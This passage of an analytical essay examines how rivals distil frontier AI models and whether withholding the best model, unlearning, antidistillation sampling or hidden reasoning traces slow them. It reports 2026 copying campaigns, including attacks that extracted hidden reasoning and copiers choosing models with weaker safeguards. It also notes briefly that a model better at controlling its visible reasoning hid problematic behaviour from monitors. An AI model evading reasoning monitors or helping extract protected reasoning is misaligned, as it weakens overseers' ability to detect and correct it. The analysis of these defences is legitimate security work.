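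A copier can learn more from the same access by using a better training method. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student model practised long tasks with advice from a stronger model and was then tested without it. Students that learned only from what they had solved without help succeeded 52.1% of the time. Students that imitated the advised responses reached 55.4%, a gain of about 3 points. When the training instead used the advice to score the student's own attempts, success rose to 59.8%, a gain of nearly 8 points. A company's measurement of how much a copier can learn from its public model could therefore be out of date a year later.

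The best-known demonstration of learning from text came from DeepSeek. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, and used 800,000 examples of R1's output to train smaller models that other companies had published. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports these scores, in per cent, for the teacher and two of its students:

| Test | R1 | Student with 32 billion weights | Student with 1.5 billion weights |
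|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8 | 72.6 | 28.9 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.3 | 94.3 | 83.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5 | 62.1 | 33.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 65.9 | 57.2 | 16.9 |

The larger student reached between 87% and 97% of its teacher's score, with about a twentieth as many weights. The smaller one reached 86% of its teacher's score on the easier mathematics test but only 26% on programming. DeepSeek could use its teacher's complete reasoning traces, so a copier without them might do worse.

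These percentages also include what the student already knew. An ordinary version of the same 32-billion-weight model, not trained on R1's outputs, scored 26.7 on AIME and 49.0 on GPQA. Training on those outputs closed 86% of the gap to R1 in competition mathematics and 58% in science. It may have closed less of the gap in science because the questions depend more on knowledge, which a student can't work out by imitating another model's reasoning.

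*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists two other models that suggest how much a weaker teacher matters when the student learns from text. Both have 32 billion weights and learned from 17,000 examples. Sky-T1 scored 43.3 on AIME after learning from a teacher that scored 50.0, and Bespoke-32B scored 63.3 after learning from R1, which scored 79.8. The teachers' scores differed by about 30 points and the students' by 20. The teacher may not explain all of the students' difference, because separate teams built the two models and chose their examples differently. Still, the effect is much larger than the capacity gap would lead one to expect, and it favours withholding.

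### How a copier can overtake the public model

Muennighoff and colleagues set out to find how few examples a student needs. They collected 59,029 difficult questions, had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking model write out its reasoning and answers, and selected 1,000 examples that were hard, varied and well presented. Training an existing Qwen model with 32 billion weights on these took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised its AIME score from 26.7 to 50.0, compared with the teacher's 60.0. The score reached 56.7 when they also added the word "Wait" each time the model tried to end its reasoning, to keep it from stopping too early.

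The test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, but an improvement of seven problems is hard to dismiss as luck. The choice of examples mattered a great deal. A random 1,000 examples gave a score of 36.7, while all 59,000 gave 53.3, only one problem more than the chosen 1,000. These two runs also capped the length of the model's reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum lists the number of outputs a copier obtains as one factor in what it gains, though a small number was enough here.

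Only about 54% of the 1,000 solutions were correct, so the student can't have learned mathematics from them the way a pupil learns from a textbook. Muennighoff and colleagues think the student had already seen a great deal of reasoning in its original training, and that the examples only activated an ability it had. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also concludes that the ability was latent in the weights. For such skills, a copier needs the public model only for examples of how to use an ability its own model already has, and a fairly weak model can provide those.

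OpenAI researchers had found something similar in 2023 while working on a different problem, namely how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had weak models supervise strong ones. They trained a small model to do a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They then calculated the "performance gap recovered":

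$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher's score}}$$

The ceiling is what the strong model scores after learning from correct labels. If the weak teacher scores 60, the student scores 70 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

The student outperformed its teacher in almost every case. When GPT-4 learned from a model at about the level of GPT-2, a system four years older, it typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when the training also reinforced its own confident predictions. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest teachers, but sometimes more than 40% when the teacher was close to them in strength. They usually recovered about 10% when predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer.

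In a copier's case, the public model is the weak teacher and the copier's own model is the strong student. The student's extra ability comes from its own earlier training, not from the internal model, which the copier has never queried. So the result shows that a competent rival can learn from a weaker model without dropping to its level of ability, but it doesn't show that a company's secrets leak through its public model.

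Too much imitation can undo this advantage. Burns and colleagues pointed out that a student with unlimited examples would eventually copy its teacher perfectly, errors and all. Busbridge and colleagues observed the beginnings of this. Students larger than their teachers could beat them after a limited amount of training, but with more text their loss rose again towards the teacher's. (Their formula can't show a student winning, because the amount it adds to the teacher's loss is always positive.)

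A copier can learn more from the weaker model by choosing which of its solutions to imitate. In one experiment from *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024), a strong model scored 42.4% after learning from all of a small Llama model's solutions, and 54.2% after learning only from those with correct final answers. The researchers' own way of picking out reliable solutions did almost as well. They used the 54.2% only as a yardstick, because they were interested in problems whose answers nobody knows. But a copier interested in mathematics or programming often knows the answers, or can run the program to check that it works.

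Students may also gain when they and their teachers know different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) suggests complementary knowledge as an explanation for how a student that gets 60% of questions right could reach 75% by learning from a teacher that gets 70% right. If so, a rival that trained its model on different data could gain more from the public model than one would expect from the two models' scores.

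After imitating the public model, a copier can continue with reinforcement learning, which requires no teacher. The student attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful approaches more likely. DeepSeek raised its own large model's AIME score from 15.6 to 77.9 this way, without first giving the model worked examples. It left this step out when it trained R1's students, although it expected that the step could improve them substantially. The students' scores therefore understate what a copier with enough computing power could achieve.

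In early 2025, a copier with good reinforcement learning still seemed to need a teacher. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps, and it reached 47.0 on AIME, compared with 72.6 when the same starting model learned from R1 instead. DeepSeek had also found that its smaller models hardly improved on that test through reinforcement learning. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a small number of examples from a stronger model could improve a student more than reinforcement learning from the same starting point.

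By September 2026 there was contrary evidence. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared published versions of the same Qwen model. One trained with a newer reinforcement learning method averaged 93.6%, against 91.4% for the one that had learned from R1. Another reinforcement learning version averaged only 85.1%, probably because its practice problems were too easy. Because the top two scores are so high, the comparison is weak evidence about very hard problems, where a teacher might matter most. But it suggests that R1 had an advantage as a teacher partly because the earlier alternative was crude.

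Reinforcement learning may still not replace everything a teacher provides. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) gave models up to several hundred attempts at each problem and counted a success if any attempt was right, which measures what a model can do at all rather than what it does reliably. By this measure, a student trained on R1's outputs could solve problems that the model it started from could not. Reinforcement learning made the original model more reliable but did not expand the set of problems it could solve. I wouldn't treat this limit as permanent, because the comparison used a model with only 7 billion weights and the methods of early 2025. DeepSeek's experience also suggests that larger models gain more from this kind of training.

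Both results are consistent with a two-step process in which the copier uses the teacher's examples to widen what its model can do, then uses reinforcement learning to make the model reliable. Withholding the best model interferes only with the first step. It also can't stop a rival from developing an ability that general training produces anyway. Anthropic says Mythos's hacking skill arose this way, and rivals do similar training.

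### Did copiers only learn the style?

The best-known evidence that copying doesn't work is now more than three years old. In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's replies and announced that they had nearly matched it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested that claim by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had posted online.

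The copies learned to write confident, well-organised answers of about the right length, but the content was often wrong. The share of their replies with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's. Crowd workers, who didn't know which model had written which reply, rated about 70% of the copies' replies as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests of knowledge, programming and problem-solving, the copies did no better than the models the researchers had started with, and sometimes did worse.

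Narrow copying worked much better. On a test of factual questions, a model with 13 billion weights scored 20 before copying, and ChatGPT scored 31. Training the model on broad conversations lowered its score to 15. Training it instead on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the test raised its score to 27. So even in 2023, a copier with a specific target could close more than half the gap with ChatGPT.

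Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle for copiers was a weak starting model. Starting with a larger model helped far more than training on additional ChatGPT replies. They expected imitation to work well for someone who already had a powerful model, but to fail when the starting model was far behind its target. They also thought companies that built their lead on large amounts of data and computing power were well placed to keep it.

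Gudibande and colleagues' explanation has held up better than their paper's title. The model used in *s1* was much stronger than the ones available to copiers in 2023, and it needed only 1,000 examples. These were long solutions to hard problems, from which a student model could learn a method, rather than the casual conversations used earlier. The later gains showed up on tests with definite answers, where a confident tone doesn't raise the score. Copiers can now also add reinforcement learning, which Gudibande and colleagues mentioned as a possibility but didn't try.

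Part of the warning still holds. Kajitsuka and colleagues found in 2026 that many student models got worse at mathematics after learning from a stronger model's reasoning. Those students were already extensively trained and had little to gain from the examples. Facts are also harder to copy than methods, because a copier has to ask about them more or less one by one. A model that learns to repeat answers it has no basis for knowing may learn to guess. An internal model that is stronger because it knows more should therefore be safer from copying through its public counterpart than one that is stronger because it reasons better.

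### A worked example

Suppose the internal model scores 90 on some broad test, the public model scores 75, and a copier's student gets 90% of its teacher's score, which is close to what R1's larger student got. The copier would reach 81 if the company released the internal model, but only 67.5 if the company withheld it. Withholding therefore lowers the copier's score by 13.5 points, which is 90% of the 15-point gap between the two models. On these assumptions the protection is always a fraction of that gap, so a company gets very little protection if its public model is almost as good as its internal one.

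Suppose the copier then adds 10 points in six months through its own reinforcement learning. It reaches 77.5 and overtakes the public model. It could have started at 81 by copying the internal model. Its gap to that score has shrunk from 13.5 points to 3.5, or from about eight months of work at this pace to about two. But if it had started at 81, it could have reached 91 in the same six months, so it is still 13.5 points behind where it could have been.

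In practice the difference in points might shrink as well, because points are usually harder to gain near the top of a test. It would also shrink if reinforcement learning brought both versions of the copier's model to the same limit. But if a stronger teacher raises that limit, as the 2025 experiment with many attempts per problem suggests, the difference could last or grow.

The 90% figure also doesn't account for how good the copier's own model was at the start. Suppose instead that it scores 60 before any copying, and that copying closes 70% of the gap to the teacher, as the 1,000 examples did on AIME in *s1*. The copier would then reach 81 from the internal model and 70.5 from the public one. If its model already scores 75, copying the public model would gain it nothing by this calculation, while copying the internal model could take it to 85.5. Real models have different strengths,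 so a copier can still learn something from a teacher with the same score. But the closer the copier is to the frontier, the worse the public model is as a substitute for the internal one.

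## Can the public model be built to give less away?

Besides withholding its best model, a company can try to make the public model less useful for training copies than its ability would suggest. In the worked example, the copier's student model reached 90% of the public model's score of 75, or 67.5. If the company could cut that to 80%, the student would reach only 60.

A company can leave particular skills out of the public model, alter its answers so that models trained on them learn less, or hide its reasoning traces. Leaving a skill out is the most reliable method, but customers lose the skill too. Altering answers has done badly in tests against copiers who put in some effort, and hiding the traces seems to help only somewhat.

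### Leaving skills out

No prompt can draw out a skill that the public model doesn't have. A model that has the skill but refuses to use it is less secure, because a jailbreak may still draw it out.

The surest way to keep a skill out of the public model is to remove everything about it from the training text, but this requires sorting all of that text. A method that takes less work, called unlearning, trains a finished model to do badly on examples of the unwanted skill and well on everything else. This usually suppresses the skill without removing it, and a little further training, known as fine-tuning, brings it back.

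In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then tried to remove the Korean. They trained it to match the output probabilities of a model that had seen only English, until the two behaved almost identically. But when they then trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. They also trained a new network, starting from random weights, to match the same English-only model. This network learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did, so the formerly bilingual model's weights had evidently kept some Korean that its outputs didn't reveal.

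A company wouldn't normally have a model that had never learned the unwanted skill. Lee and colleagues therefore tried ordinary unlearning on the bilingual model, then distilled the result into a fresh network. They did the same with a model that could do arithmetic, keeping addition and subtraction but removing multiplication and division. With each of three unlearning methods, the distilled model resisted relearning better than the model it was distilled from. Sometimes it resisted nearly as well as a model trained only on filtered text.

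Distillation worked less well when the unlearning was poor. One unlearning method left the arithmetic model with 62% accuracy on the skills it was meant to keep and 6.8% on those it was meant to lose, compared with 80% and 1.3% for a better method. After distillation, the model from the poorer method was less resistant to relearning.

Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it. They set the damaged model's weights to

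$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ stands for the suppressed model's weights, $N$ for random numbers, $\alpha$ for the amount of damage and $\beta$ for the size of the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for example, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value and gains 0.06 times a random number. With both set to 1, nothing of the old model remains. The undamaged suppressed model then acts as the teacher, and the damaged copy usually trains until it recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the skills worth keeping.

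Damaging the model more made the removal more durable, but the repair then took more computing power. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered text. This took 60–80% of the computing power needed for retraining, and the researchers had to label only 0.01% of the training text.

A company that already plans to distil its internal model into a public one could, at little extra expense, suppress the unwanted skill in a copy of the internal model and use that copy as the teacher. But the public model has to start from random weights or from weights that have been badly damaged. If the company instead fine-tunes an existing small model on the teacher's answers, that model may keep whatever it had already learned about the unwanted skill.

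Durable removal matters most for open-weight models and stolen weights, because anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them. Customers who can only query a model usually can't fine-tune it, though they can try jailbreaks. Unless a jailbreak works, a suppressed skill probably won't leak through the model's ordinary outputs. The fresh networks in these experiments learned from full output probabilities, which is more than most copiers get, and still didn't learn the suppressed Korean.

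Removing a skill can also harm the rest of the model. Lee and colleagues tried the damage-and-repair method on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, to remove knowledge relevant to biological and cyber attacks. The knowledge became harder to restore, but the model scored 4.88% lower on average on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Other unlearning methods had a similar trade-off in this experiment. The researchers suspected that they hadn't repaired the model for long enough, since the repair used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. That is plausible, because their method clearly beat the others in the smaller experiments, where the repair was more thorough.

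Some skills, such as Mythos's programming and hacking, are also much harder to separate than English and Korean. A company that leaves programming skill in the public model for its customers gives copiers a skill they can build on. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a student trained on many harmless answers about coding and defensive security may learn skills that also help with attacks.

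This method suits narrow, dangerous knowledge that few customers need. It does much less to protect a company's general lead, because the skills rivals most want to copy are usually the ones customers want to buy. A company can get some of the same benefit without changing the weights. Anthropic, for example, has a weaker model answer certain requests to Fable. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* considers such restrictions sensible for cybersecurity, where the gain in safety justifies the inconvenience.

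### Making answers harder to learn from

Another approach is to have the public model write answers that people can use but other models can't easily learn from. A model often has several acceptable ways to continue a sentence. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that favours the words that would do the most harm to a model trained on them.

The company doesn't know which model a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, or proxy. Imagine that it trained the proxy for one small step on a possible next word, $x$, and then measured the change in the proxy's loss on a set of test problems:

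$$\Delta(x) = \ell\big(\theta_P + \eta \nabla \log p(x;\theta_P)\big) - \ell(\theta_P)$$

Here $\theta_P$ stands for the proxy's weights, $\ell$ for its loss on the test problems, $p(x;\theta_P)$ for the probability it gives the word, and $\eta$ for the step size. The gradient, $\nabla$, gives the direction in which to change the weights to make the word more likely. If $\Delta$ is positive, learning the word has made the proxy worse at the test problems.

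Doing this for every possible word at every position would be far too slow. But when the step is very small, $\Delta$ depends only on how well the direction that makes the word more likely lines up with the direction that makes the proxy worse at the problems. The company can move along either direction and measure along the other, with the same result. So it can make the proxy slightly worse, just once, and find the words that would harm a student by seeing which ones become more likely.

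In practice, the method works as follows:

1. Before the teacher answers any prompts, compute $g$, the direction that raises the proxy's loss on the test problems fastest.
2. Make two copies of the proxy, one moved a small distance $\epsilon$ along $g$ and the other moved the same distance in the opposite direction. The first is slightly worse at the problems and the second slightly better.
3. At each position in an answer, compare the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next word. This yields an estimate of the harm:

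$$\widehat{\Delta}(x) = \frac{\log p(x;\theta_P+\epsilon g)-\log p(x;\theta_P-\epsilon g)}{2\epsilon}$$

4. Adjust the teacher's probabilities and draw the next word from the result:

$$q(x) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\log p(x;\theta_T)}{\tau}+\lambda\widehat{\Delta}(x)\right)$$

In the last formula, $\theta_T$ is the teacher's weights, $\tau$ is the temperature, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. The first term favours words to which the teacher gives a high probability, and the second favours words that would harm a student.

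Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the teacher would write "so" with a probability of 60% and "thus" with a probability of 40%. If the second term is −0.5 for "so" and +0.5 for "thus", the probabilities become about 36% and 64%. The sentence makes sense with either word. A nonsensical word with a probability of 0.01% would stay below 0.02% even with the same boost as "thus". A larger $\lambda$ harms students more but also pushes the teacher towards worse answers.

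Savani and colleagues used a teacher with 7 billion weights and a student with 3 billion. The proxy came from a different model family than the student, as it probably would in practice. On MMLU, the teacher scored 72% and the student scored 52% when there was no defence. With a defence that made the teacher lose 4% of its accuracy, the student scored as little as 40%. When the researchers instead raised the temperature until the teacher lost the same amount of accuracy, the student still scored about 52%.

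In another comparison, the defence left the student worse than it had been before copying, while the teacher still scored 70%. Raising the teacher's temperature did the same harm only when the teacher's score fell to 20%. The method therefore does more than add random errors, at least against a copier who takes no countermeasures.

Two studies in 2026 tested the defence against more determined copiers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) used the same models on primary-school maths problems. On those problems, the defence had cut the student's accuracy by about 40%, but it had also cut the teacher's by 20%. That result was for a copier who asked each question once and trained on whatever came back.

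Lightly processing the collected answers, without extra queries, made copying worthwhile again at every setting that left the teacher reasonably accurate. With twice as many queries, students recovered almost all of the lost accuracy at the three weakest of the five settings tested.

The company can't easily prevent this by limiting queries. Honest customers have to ask again when the altered model gets something wrong, so stronger defences make them send more queries too. Libon and colleagues estimated that, at the stronger settings, a copier who sent no more queries than an honest customer would still recover nearly all of the lost accuracy.

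*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* tested whether the harm to a student model would last if the copier kept training it. The students had only half a billion weights. At its three strengths, the defence cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. At first, students of the altered teachers did worse than a student of the unaltered one. After reinforcement learning, the students from the 10% and 30% settings had almost caught up with the unaltered teacher's student. They also did better than a model trained with reinforcement learning without copying a teacher.

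Only the strongest setting did lasting harm, but at that setting the teacher lost 86% of its accuracy, which no customer would want. Even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial product. The models tested were very small and worked on mathematics, so the result might not hold for a large model doing other work. But the two studies weakened the defence in different ways, and a serious rival could use both. Antidistillation sampling may deter casual copiers, but it probably adds little lasting protection to withholding.

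Companies have already tried altering what their models produce. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, which showed that Anthropic's system silently added made-up tool definitions to some sessions to defend against copying. They warn that a defence tested only against weak copiers can be worse than none, because a company may rely on it and stop looking for something better.

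Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, proposed putting the defence into the distillation itself. Instead of the original model, customers would query a group of distilled models with different designs, whose predictions the company averages. Each one trains against a simulated copier:

$$\min_{d}\,\max_{f_s}\;\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_t(x),d(x)\big)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_s(\tilde{x}),d(\tilde{x})\big)\Big]$$

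The original model is $f_t$, the public model is $d$ and the simulated copy is $f_s$. The function $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart two models' predictions are. The first term keeps the public model close to the original on ordinary inputs, $x$. The second favours a public model that is hard to imitate on $\tilde{x}$, altered inputs that stand in for a copier's queries. Training alternates between teaching the simulated copy to imitate the public model and changing the public model to make the next round of copying harder. Averaging several models makes the answers more reliable for customers, and the mixture of designs is meant to be difficult for a single student model to match.

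This method would fit well with withholding, since the company is distilling a public model anyway. But Cheng and colleagues designed it for classifiers, which choose among a fixed set of labels, and they imitated a copier's queries by cropping, flipping and recolouring images. A version for language models would need a realistic substitute for a copier's prompts, and the company might have to run several models to produce each word. The method would also have to withstand the kind of further training that weakened antidistillation sampling.

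### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full trace, which can contain steps that the final answer leaves out.

In November 2026 OpenAI described an internal study of how much it helps to hide a model's exact reasoning traces. Researchers trained two versions of the same pretrained student on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. One version learned from what customers normally see, which is the teacher's final answers, summaries of its reasoning and its tool use. The other learned from the teacher's exact reasoning traces. OpenAI wanted to know how much additional hacking ability the exact traces would pass on.

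After fine-tuning, the student trained on exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity tests than the one trained on summaries. But after reinforcement learning, it led only with the largest amount of computing power tested, and the student trained on summaries did better with less, according to the Spanish news site OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. This is the computing power a student may use on the test problems, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* explains.

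OpenAI concluded that protecting the traces could limit the spread of hacking skills. The study lends this some support, because someone attempting a difficult attack would probably let the model work for a long time. But it also suggests that a copier with a smaller budget for running its model loses little or nothing by seeing only summaries, provided it can do its own reinforcement learning.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* found even less benefit from hiding traces. A 3-billion-weight model trained on material derived from the summaries and answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini did about as well in mathematics, after reinforcement learning, as a model trained on the full traces. A student model seems to need the main steps of a solution more than the teacher's exact words, because it can learn through practice to carry out the steps reliably. That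 would also explain why a more informative summary helps both customers and copiers. The experiment didn't include hacking or long programming tasks, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding that exact traces helped at the largest budget.

Hiding traces also works only if outsiders can't get them back. Hidden traces had been recoverable from leading companies' models earlier in 2026, and the companies have since strengthened their protections, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports. OpenAI tested its new protections with automated attacks that adapted to the model's responses, launched by six different attacking models. The average success rates were:

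| What the attacks tried to recover | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the number of attempts a copier needed per trace would have risen from about two to about 500 for earlier traces, and from about four to about 110 for current requests. That is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants thousands of traces, especially as OpenAI also bans accounts it links to copying campaigns. But attempts aren't really independent, because a copier who found a reliable method could reuse it. A low average success rate for known attacks also doesn't rule out a new attack that works.

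Part of the improvement came from training the model to recognise and refuse attempts to extract its reasoning, while still explaining its answers to ordinary users. Classifiers also check the model's inputs and outputs, including the data it sends to other software.

Some of the changes inconvenience developers. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI's system now discards stored reasoning if a developer edits earlier messages, switches to an older model or changes the account. A program that shortens old messages during a long task could therefore make the model lose some of its earlier reasoning.

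Hiding reasoning traces also takes away one way for customers to check the model's work. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O’Shei (2026) objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it when a model works on its own for a long time. Traces aren't always reliable, but they often give the first sign that something is going wrong. Without them, a customer may not notice until the model has done something destructive, such as deleting files.

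OpenAI itself relies on traces for this purpose. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists monitoring of models' reasoning among OpenAI's layers of defence. The company has also said that reasoning may be a richer source of warning signs than actions and final answers alone, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). So OpenAI keeps a check that its customers don't have. Customers can still read the summaries, test the results and limit what the model may do, but a summary may leave out a detail that would have worried them.

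The loss would matter less if reasoning traces became less informative. Campus Technology reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what appears in its reasoning, which made some problematic behaviour harder to detect. But this also makes OpenAI's own monitoring less reliable, and gives customers more reason to want someone besides OpenAI to check whatever the traces still reveal.

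Withholding the best model might make this trade-off easier. A public model's reasoning traces are less useful to rivals whose own models are nearly as good, so a company that keeps a much stronger model to itself could show customers more of the public model's reasoning with less risk. Doing so would help copiers a little more to reach the public model's level, but it would not directly expose the reasoning of the model the company most wants to protect.

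## What have copiers taken so far, and has withholding slowed them?

In 2026 Anthropic attributed about 200 million exchanges (each a request and its reply) with its Claude models to Chinese companies that it accused of copying them. OpenAI reported similar campaigns against its own models. The copiers went after models that any customer could use, and Anthropic saw no attempts to copy Mythos while it withheld that model. By November, about eight months after Anthropic's staff first used Mythos, a Chinese open-weight model had roughly matched it in general ability. Nobody knows whether the Chinese model would have caught up sooner if Mythos had been on sale.

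### The 2026 campaigns

The accusations go back to early 2025. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek* reports that OpenAI said it had evidence DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. Anthropic published the first detailed counts a year later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It attributed over 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

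Anthropic said that each campaign targeted the abilities that most set Claude apart, such as programming, using software tools and working independently through long tasks. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, and a copier can use such grades as the reward in its own reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also asked Claude to rewrite replies to politically sensitive questions so that they would satisfy Chinese censors.

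In September Anthropic reported on seven more campaigns by Chinese companies, including the original three, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It gave counts for five of them:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
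| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | – |

The seventh company, SenseTime, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax had used a shell company to set up a service that resold access to American models, and Anthropic suspects that the service's purpose was to collect the conversations.

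The periods differ too much for a fair ranking, but the growth is large. In July, DeepSeek sent about 860,000 requests a day, more than five times the total Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Some of the growth may reflect better detection.

Copiers used Claude for more than generating training data. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as their own models' work. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, and saved at least some of the replies for training. Zhipu used most of its requests to tidy up reasoning traces it had already collected. Besides collecting Claude's answers, Alibaba had it help build practice environments for reinforcement learning and research new model designs.

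Even so, the counts are very large by the standards of published experiments. Alibaba's total is nearly 190 times the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to train R1's student models. Anthropic says Alibaba trained three successive versions of its Qwen models on what it collected.

OpenAI's best-documented case was smaller and had a narrower target. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of its models, starting in the first week of July. On July 24 and 25 the company counted 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users, and it later found related activity across more than 15,000 users, according to The Tribune. It had stopped the campaign by July 28. These figures cover only requests that fitted a particular extraction pattern, so they don't measure the copying of ordinary answers. Tom's Hardware points out that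 OpenAI didn't say how many attempts worked.

By November OpenAI was taking action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and Asianet Newsable reports that the pace had risen sharply over the summer. The number of copiers may be much smaller, since a single network that Moonshot used to reach Claude had 5,380 accounts.

### How the accused companies replied

In July, Moonshot publicly denied the main charge against it, that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

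By the end of September OpenAI was more confident, and attributed the core of the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot, though it wasn't sure that everyone involved belonged to one group. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for this attribution. In November OpenAI also attributed some attempts to DeepSeek, according to OKDIARIO.

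Moonshot's denial and OpenAI's accusation could both be true. Moonshot launched K3 on July 16, eight days before the surge in requests, so any responses could only have helped a later model.

The Chinese government had already called such complaints groundless (The Insider, *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*). In September it threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

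Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, because it is in the American companies' own records. But Anthropic said it had traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, matched Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's published product plans. In some cases other companies had seen the same copiers on their own systems. It would be surprising if all of this were mistaken, and a flat denial about one model addresses little of it.

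### Copiers follow the best teacher they can use

Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to it. MiniMax evidently thought a better model to copy from was worth changing its plans for, even while it was preparing to release a model of its own.

Once a copier has its accounts and prompts ready, it can start collecting a new model's answers almost immediately. The company's lead over that copier then depends on how long the copier takes to gather enough answers, train on them and release the result. Withholding a model for three months delays the start of this process by three months but doesn't slow the process itself. A company could also try to release its model just after a rival finishes training, so that the rival couldn't use the new answers until its next version. The company would rarely know when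 that was, although Anthropic did detect MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

However, more than half of MiniMax's traffic stayed on older models, and other copiers used them too. Alibaba's campaign targeted Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and ran until July, although Opus 4.8 was on sale by June. Zhipu tried to learn hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's best public model, but gave up when Fable's filters spoiled the results. Its staff switched to Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Copiers therefore seem to care about how much useful material they can get from a model as well as how capable it is.

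Zhipu's switch also points to a weakness in withholding when only one company does it. In October The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, after Anthropic made Claude's reasoning harder to extract. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that the report relied on anonymous sources and that nobody had published technical records to support it. Anthropic's early evidence was that copiers were collecting 90% to 99% less data under its new safeguards. If the report is right, though, the main effect of those safeguards was that the copiers switched to a competitor.

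Even a 99% cut in exchanges might not be enough. One per cent of Alibaba's exchanges would be about 1.5 million, which is more than DeepSeek used to train smaller models on R1's outputs.

### How much of the followers' progress comes from copying?

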